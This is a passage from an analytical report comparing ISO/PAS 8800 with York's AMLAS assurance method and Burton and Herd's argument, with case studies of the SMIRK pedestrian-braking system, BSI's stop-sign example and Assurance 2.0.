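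### Annex B and Burton's argument

Annex B contains an example assurance argument. In the August 2024 draft, about 12 pages of the annex cover an argument pattern for supervised machine learning, and about three cover assurance claim points, the markers that Hawkins, Kelly and their Virginia colleagues introduced in 2011. Both are central to AMLAS. The annex gives three examples of claim points, one each for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence, which are the same three uses as in the 2011 paper.

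ISO therefore adopted assurance claim points in their original role, though only in an informative annex. The argument pattern is harder to trace because ISO's free samples include the annex's headings but not its claims. The best available approach is to compare the clauses that supply the argument's evidence with the two candidate sources.

The sources' top-level claims barely differ. In AMLAS, the claim is that the machine-learning component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Burton and Herd claim that the machine-learning system meets its guarantees with an acceptable failure rate, as long as certain assumptions hold.

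The AMLAS argument and Burton and Herd's differ more at the next level. AMLAS divides its argument into development and deployment, and attaches the data and learning arguments from the side. Burton and Herd's argument is that developers have found the functional insufficiencies and their causes, and have minimised or mitigated them. Five claims support this, one each about requirements, data, design, performance and operation. ISO/PAS 8800 has a main clause on each of these subjects.

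The resemblance is closest in the details of Clauses 9 and 10, as Hawkins restates them. The table's first three rows list the work products of Clause 9, and the other four list the objectives of Clause 10.

| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Burton and Herd's claim (2023) | Closest part of AMLAS (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the input space | The input domain is defined well enough | Description of the environment, in scoping |
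| AI safety requirements | The requirements are complete and consistent | Requirements stage |
| Known insufficiencies | The limits of performance are defined well enough to keep the wider system safe | Log of expected errors, in deployment |
| Justified choice of AI technology | The chosen technology can meet the requirements | Choice of model, in model learning |
| Measures to meet the requirements before deployment | Measures during development reduce insufficiencies | Development log, in model learning |
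| Architecture that mitigates remaining insufficiencies | Architecture mitigates known insufficiencies | Mostly left to the wider system |
| Requirements met on the target hardware | Performance in development represents performance in use | Deployment stage |

All seven items appear in the same order in the ISO document and the article, whereas AMLAS spreads them over four stages. The wording is also close, since ISO's objective is "a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" and Burton and Herd want "a complete and consistent set of safety requirements". Dividing the material the same way and putting it in the same order is much stronger evidence of a link than covering the same topic, so the ISO document is clearly more closely related to Burton's argument than to AMLAS.

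The article may not be the source of the structure, however. ISO had been working on the document for at least a year and a half when the article came out in April 2023. Burton and Herd mostly write about an "ML model" or "ML system", but in this part of the argument they refer to safety requirements "allocated to the AI system", which is ISO's phrase. Burton may have taken the structure from the committee's draft.

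In either case, York's contribution was mixed with other people's. Besides AMLAS, the article's argument draws on the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, two papers that Burton co-wrote, and a survey by other researchers. The claim points are easier to attribute, since Burton and Herd cite the 2011 paper for them. The draft annex has claim points on an assumption labelled A2 and a strategy labelled S1. Both labels also appear in the article, but they are too common to prove a link.

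A citation of AMLAS in the bibliography of ISO/PAS 8800 would add a little evidence of influence. It would confirm that the drafters knew of AMLAS, but that is hardly in doubt, because their convenor had cited it in 2023. The bibliography starts on page 167, and the free samples don't include its entries, so they don't show whether it cites AMLAS. ISO (2024) sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs.

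A second possible route from York to ISO/PAS 8800 was through Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author. BSI describes him as a member of AUE/32/1, the British committee that mirrors ISO's subcommittee on vehicle electronics. The description dates from January 2025 and doesn't include the date he joined, so he may have joined too late to comment on the drafts.

### What ISO added

Some of ISO/PAS 8800 has no real counterpart in AMLAS. One annex examines parts of ISO 26262 to find where they don't fit machine learning, continuing work that Salay and colleagues began in 2017. ISO's draft tailors the parts on system and software development. Another annex explains how to identify software units in a neural network, where a unit could be a layer, a group of layers or the whole network.

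AMLAS also has no stage for random hardware faults. A fault in the shuttle's memory could change some of the detector's parameters, and even a well-trained detector might then miss signs it had recognised before. ISO mostly refers developers to ISO 26262 for this. As Hawkins restates the rule, they must meet that standard's requirements for random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults. Burton and Herd likewise leave such faults to a separate argument.

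Clause 15 covers confidence in the software tools developers use to build a model. A bug in a labelling tool could shift every box around a stop sign by ten pixels. If the same tool labelled the test pictures, the detector could score well and still put signs in the wrong place. ISO's original proposal already mentioned tool qualification. The clause also draws on TR 5469 and on ISO/PAS 21448, which in 2019 suggested treating parts of the training process as tools.

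The comparison on field data depends on the version of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues discuss monitoring throughout a component's life in their 2025 account, which came out after ISO/PAS 8800. The 2021 guidance, which the drafters could have used, focuses on integrating and testing the model and has no stage for collecting data from vehicles and retraining. But ISO 21448 had included a clause on monitoring after release since its 2021 draft.

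### Why the pattern is optional

Argument patterns are an essential part of AMLAS, whereas Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument but leaves its structure to the developer. The standard does include a pattern in Annex B, but it is only informative.

ISO says that uses of AI and their safety requirements vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, to specify in detail what process or product would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It therefore concentrated on principles for building an argument for each project. In the scope statement, ISO similarly says that the document is mainly about machine learning but doesn't focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

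This is a good reason not to set thresholds, since a rule about overlapping boxes suits a sign detector but not an engine controller. It's a weaker reason to make the pattern optional, because York's patterns don't contain thresholds either, only blanks for developers to fill in. A committee could have required a few general claims, such as that the data are sufficient, and left the details to developers.

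The drafters may have had other reasons. For example, large manufacturers already have their own ways of writing safety cases, and a compulsory structure might have been harder to agree on. But ISO hasn't published a reason for the status of Annex B in particular, and there is no public record that anyone proposed making it normative.

Joyce and colleagues see ISO/PAS 8800's emphasis on argument as a strength. They call the document pivotal because it isn't a "patch-like accommodation" of AI within a conventional approach, and they recommend it as an interim solution for aerospace and other industries. Those industries would find it harder to use if the main text were full of rules for cameras and road signs.

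### The revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. One plan was to split it into two publicly available specifications, but on 16 March ISO abandoned the proposal for the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained the general requirements. By then ISO had received a proposal, dated 3 March, to make Part 2 a full International Standard instead.

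On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. Part 2 will contain general requirements and the safety lifecycle, and ISO intends these to apply to any AI technology and any use. Later parts can add more detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, and examples of applications.

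The split could increase or reduce York's influence. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, so most of it is too specific for Part 2. If the drafters move everything specific out of the general requirements, those requirements may resemble AMLAS less than ISO/PAS 8800 does. However, a part on machine learning would be a natural place for the pattern in Annex B, and ISO could make the pattern more detailed or even normative. The stated reason for avoiding detail would also be much weaker, because a part about one method wouldn't have to suit every kind of AI. York's researchers would still need to persuade a committee, and a full standard requires broader support than a PAS.

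### Models that drive end to end

The split matters most for end-to-end driving, in which one model turns camera images directly into steering and braking. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 both depend on engineers assigning part of the vehicle's safety to a component. But an end-to-end vehicle may have no separate stop-sign detector that engineers could require to find 95% of signs. The model does nearly all the driving, so its safety requirements are almost those of the whole vehicle.

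The general requirements in Part 2 should still be usable. Developers can define the input space, look for causes of insufficiencies, collect field data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The criticism in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* might matter less, because developers would divide the acceptable risk among fewer components. But they would have to demonstrate a very low accident rate for one large model, without simpler intermediate requirements to check.

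York's method would need more adaptation for end-to-end models. Developers can train these models on recordings of human drivers, which is a form of supervised learning, so the AMLAS data stage applies in principle. But the completeness requirement would be enormous. The stop-sign example already has 1,728 combinations of conditions, and an end-to-end model also needs examples of junctions, roadworks, cyclists and everything else a driver deals with. A situation may also have several correct answers, since one good driver might slow down for a cyclist where another would overtake.

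Verification is also harder for an end-to-end model than for a sign detector, because the model's steering changes what the camera sees next. If it steers slightly too far left, small errors can build up until the vehicle is somewhere no human driver would have put it. Testing on a fixed set of pictures can't reveal this, so developers need simulation or real driving, where the model's actions affect its later input. The adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning by York's Imrie and colleagues may be a better starting point, because it replaces fixed data sets with plans for training and testing.

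Developers could keep part of the original approach by adding a separate safety check, such as a conventional system that brakes for mapped stop signs whatever the model does, and assigning it a measurable requirement. Alternatively, they could train the end-to-end model to report the signs it recognises as well as to steer. They would then have a detection rate to test, but they would also need evidence that the model uses those detections when it drives, because it could report a stop sign correctly and still fail to stop.

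## Applications that combine York's method with the standards

At least one team outside York has applied AMLAS and a vehicle standard to the same system. In a two-year Swedish project, Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448, and published the code, data and safety case. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS without its inventors. They still had some help from York, because the developers of AMLAS gave them a workshop at their invitation. They also took most of their requirements from the 2020 study of pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof and York researchers.

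### Joining AMLAS to ISO 21448

The engineers gave SMIRK a very small operational design domain (ODD). The car drives on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a trained detector checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the picture resembles the training data. It uses a second model that compresses the picture and rebuilds it. Because this model was trained only on pictures from that data, it rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly, and a large error stops SMIRK from braking.

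After building a prototype, the engineers used the ISO 21448 process to write requirements for the whole system. At a workshop, they identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something harmless, such as a traffic cone. They judged a missed pedestrian to be more severe, but the driver could still brake in that case, while a driver could do almost nothing about unexpected braking.

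The team then applied AMLAS, using the workshop's results to support the scoping argument's assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct. The engineers then worked through both methods repeatedly. Borg and colleagues concluded that the two are "compatible and complementary".

AMLAS required 34 items: six blank argument patterns, six completed arguments, three data sets, the model itself, and 18 descriptions, requirements, logs and test results. Two of the items came from formal inspections, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read a specification separately and then compared their findings. The reviewers added two requirements, that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance.

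The simulator offered eight human figures, and the engineers recorded each in 616 scenarios. They used different figures for development, internal testing and verification, so the verification data contained only figures that were new to the detector: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that hadn't developed the model ran the verification.

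### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements on the verification data. The table gives the results for the four main ones.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
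| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the cage. But the cage also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. The result for repeated misses is acceptable only because the engineers tested it against a looser limit than their requirement set. With or without the cage, SMIRK does not meet all four requirements as written.

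York's stop-sign example has no requirement like the fourth. That requirement matters because SMIRK's misses came in clusters. With the cage, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the actual figure was six times as high.

The cage added 2,762 misses at all distances, and 2,546 of these were pictures of the construction worker. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of pictures within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians in general. The human figures in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably rejected him because of his clothes. This casts doubt on the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance.

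Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome group. They checked children separately because the detector had trouble with them at long range, and confirmed that the limits held. The same check would have failed for the construction worker.

The risk to a road worker could be greater in real traffic than the percentage suggests. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for the worker at all.

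The tests of the whole system didn't expose this problem. The engineers chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost full speed. SMIRK also correctly ignored spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 other scenarios.

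### What the SMIRK team found difficult

ISO 21448 requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which was hard to do in the simulator because a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts there. A real country road has deer, road signs and plastic bags that might look like people, whereas SMIRK's simulated scenes had a few geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify data requirements for such non-pedestrians in a simulator.

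The safety cage was also unreliable at close range, where it confused cylinders with people. The engineers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away and recorded the weakness in the log of errors that AMLAS requires. The people who design the rest of the car can use the log to see which mistakes to expect.

The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what its test results meant. If the detector found a pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped the correct one by less than half, the team counted the result as a false positive. Newcomers found this hard to understand because braking would have been the right response. An assessor reading the safety case could misunderstand it too.

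The project also ran into a legal problem, because the industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions of this kind can stall a project completely. A manufacturer would keep such records internally, but it might be just as reluctant to publish a safety case.

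The source of the numerical limits is also a weakness. The engineers took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK worked acceptably with it, rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of injuries. This gap is common. Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that even a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for machine-learning components doesn't specifically address how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives.

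SMIRK is only a demonstration, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They expect the requirements would carry over to a real car, but the data management and deployment stages would change the most.

### BSI's example for ISO/PAS 8800

BSI published its worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 in January 2025, a month after the standard. In it, Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author, develops a traffic-sign detector that is almost identical to the one described by Paterson and colleagues at York. Both versions have the same three safety requirements for stop signs, the same two requirements for the model and nearly the same five for the data.

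The York manuscript is dated June 2025, but work on it may have begun long before, so it's unclear which version came first. The two versions differ mainly in vocabulary and scope.

| Part of the example | York's version | BSI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions the detector must handle | Description of the environment | "Input space", covering both the driving conditions and the format of the pictures |
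| Records | Lettered AMLAS documents | Work products from ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Argument | Safety case built from six patterns | Safety assurance argument in five fragments |
| List of UK signs | The Highway Code | The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016 |
| Unusable pictures | Not covered | Software may reject them and trigger a safe state |
| Synthetic pictures for training | Added for heavy rain | Mathematical models for fog, generative AI for glare and rain |
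| Deployment | Engineers repeat the tests on the vehicle's hardware | Not covered |

Hawkins doesn't mention AMLAS in the text, but the five fragments follow its first five stages in order. The sixth stage, deployment, is missing, even though ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to assess the differences between the development computers and those in the vehicle. Hawkins also lists the standard's requirement for a safety analysis of the data, but doesn't work through one. He says the example doesn't address every requirement, and it's least complete where ISO/PAS 8800 requires more than AMLAS does.

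One requirement is less clear in BSI's version than in York's. In York's, the probability of reporting a stop sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame. In BSI's, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one. But a developer could read the wording as allowing false reports as long as the detector is no more than 99% sure of them.

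### Testing the sign detector's weak points

In both versions, a mean average precision of 0.90 represents three separate safety requirements, and Hawkins warns that engineers need to understand how the score reflects all three. SMIRK's results suggest this is very difficult. When the team added the safety cage, there were 14 times as many misses, but the equivalent score for pedestrians within 80 metres fell only from 0.995 to 0.988.

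Beyond 80 metres, which is outside its ODD, SMIRK missed 24% of the children but still scored 0.94. A sign detector with the same results would meet the required score of 0.90, although the underlying safety requirement allows it to miss only 5% of signs. This can happen because the score summarises performance across many confidence thresholds, while a vehicle uses only one.

The SMIRK team avoided the problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of error. It also measured position errors directly, and the largest was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit of 50. The sign detector's engineers could do the same and use the combined score only to choose between models.

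The German pictures are a second weak point. Removing irrelevant German signs doesn't supply the missing British ones. The collection has 43 kinds of sign, whereas the UK regulations contain hundreds, and the data requirement is for an equal number of pictures of each kind. German traffic also drives on the right, so most signs are on the opposite side of the picture from British ones. Engineers can't fix this by flipping the pictures, because that would reverse the lettering.

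Hawkins explains in a footnote that the pictures should reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, but the check in the example covers only the camera's performance and resolution. If the German camera was on a car's bonnet and the new one is on the roof of a bus, the signs will appear at different angles.

The collection may also have too few pictures. It contains about 52,000, an average of 1,200 for each kind of sign, but the table of conditions has 1,728 combinations. Unless many of those combinations are impossible, showing every kind of sign in every combination would require a large number of synthetic pictures.

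The evidence on fog doesn't meet its stated aim of showing that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The detector passes up to a simulated haze level of 0.5, but the example includes no measurements of human drivers to compare this with. Like York's version, it also doesn't relate the haze level to visibility on a real road.

Despite these weaknesses, the example can still serve its main purpose of showing developers how the parts of ISO/PAS 8800 fit together. It's also good evidence that York's method can fill in the standard. But it can't establish that the standard came from York, because Hawkins was fitting his own method to a finished text. That text deliberately leaves the structure of the argument open, so other methods could fit it as well.

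### Assurance 2.0 and its criticisms of AMLAS

One such method is Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Bloomfield, who also worked on TIGARS. Developers who use it must look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and then refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater might be that the safety cage rejects people in work clothes.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, October 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. The paper uses ISO/PAS 8800 as one source of quality criteria but doesn't use AMLAS. Most of the researchers work at the University of Warwick, and one is Siddartha Khastgir, who wrote PAS 1883. Their co-author at Wayve, Eric Barbier, has a postgraduate degree in safety engineering from York, so engineers trained at York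 don't always use York's method.

Chen and colleagues say that the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce. They also say that AMLAS deals mainly with development and doesn't fully address systems that learn or adapt in use, and that engineers have to do most of the work by hand with few tools.

SMIRK supports the complaint about the effort required. Borg and colleagues needed two years, 34 items and 185 gigabytes of data for a car on an almost empty road, although the two years included building the system. They concluded that even a very restricted ODD leads to a large safety case. However, Chen and colleagues calculate that a full case in their framework would have at least 150 parts, so it may not be less work.

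The complaint about use on the road is also largely fair, since neither SMIRK nor the BSI example includes a period in service. Paterson and colleagues wrote before the criticism appeared, but their article partly answers it. They added a claim about monitoring throughout the component's life, and they refer to work on uncrewed aircraft in which engineers defined warning signs to monitor and ways to recover. They also say they plan to extend AMLAS to provide continuous assurance. Imrie and colleagues have adapted AMLAS for reinforcement learning, but that is a different problem from assuring a model that changes after release.

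York has a prototype tool for assembling the safety case, and Paterson and colleagues agree that larger projects will need practical tools. Chen and colleagues similarly provide a set of Excel worksheets but leave the software that would turn these into diagrams to future work.

Chen and colleagues criticise *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, not AMLAS, for lacking an explicit link to the vehicle standards. The criticism would be less convincing against AMLAS, since SMIRK links the method to ISO 21448 and the BSI example links its steps to ISO/PAS 8800.

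Their framework covers some things that AMLAS largely leaves out. It divides a vehicle's life into 15 steps, such as planning tests and handling incidents. For each step, developers have to justify the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and explain how they checked the evidence. To show that the right people planned the tests, for example, a company would provide their CVs and an assessment of their qualifications, whereas AMLAS does not require the test manager to have worked on cars.

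But the framework has much less detail on building the model, which Chen and colleagues include in the requirements phase, while AMLAS has a whole stage for it. The published parts of the Wayve case cover requirements, the qualifications of testers and procedures after release, but they don't include any results on how well the system drives. The two approaches would probably work better together, with AMLAS providing evidence about the model and the Warwick framework about the organisation around it. AMLAS would still be difficult to apply to an end-to-end model.

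### Single systems with no comparison

Each of these studies covers one system, and none compares the rate of accidents or defects with and without the method. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, the BSI sign detector is a teaching example, and the Wayve study is about how to organise a safety case. The SMIRK team can't tell how many of the problems it found would also have turned up in ordinary testing.

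A fairer test would have several teams build the same detector with the same budget, half using AMLAS. Outside engineers could then count the dangerous faults that remained. Paterson and colleagues say York is carrying out further case studies, but describe these as a source of "qualitative insights" into whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case. Such studies may not show whether AMLAS makes a vehicle safer.

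SMIRK provides a little evidence for each side. The team published its verification results in enough detail for an outsider to work out how often the system missed the construction worker. But although the team had completed all 34 items, its published discussion of SMIRK's errors is about children and partly hidden pedestrians rather than the construction worker.
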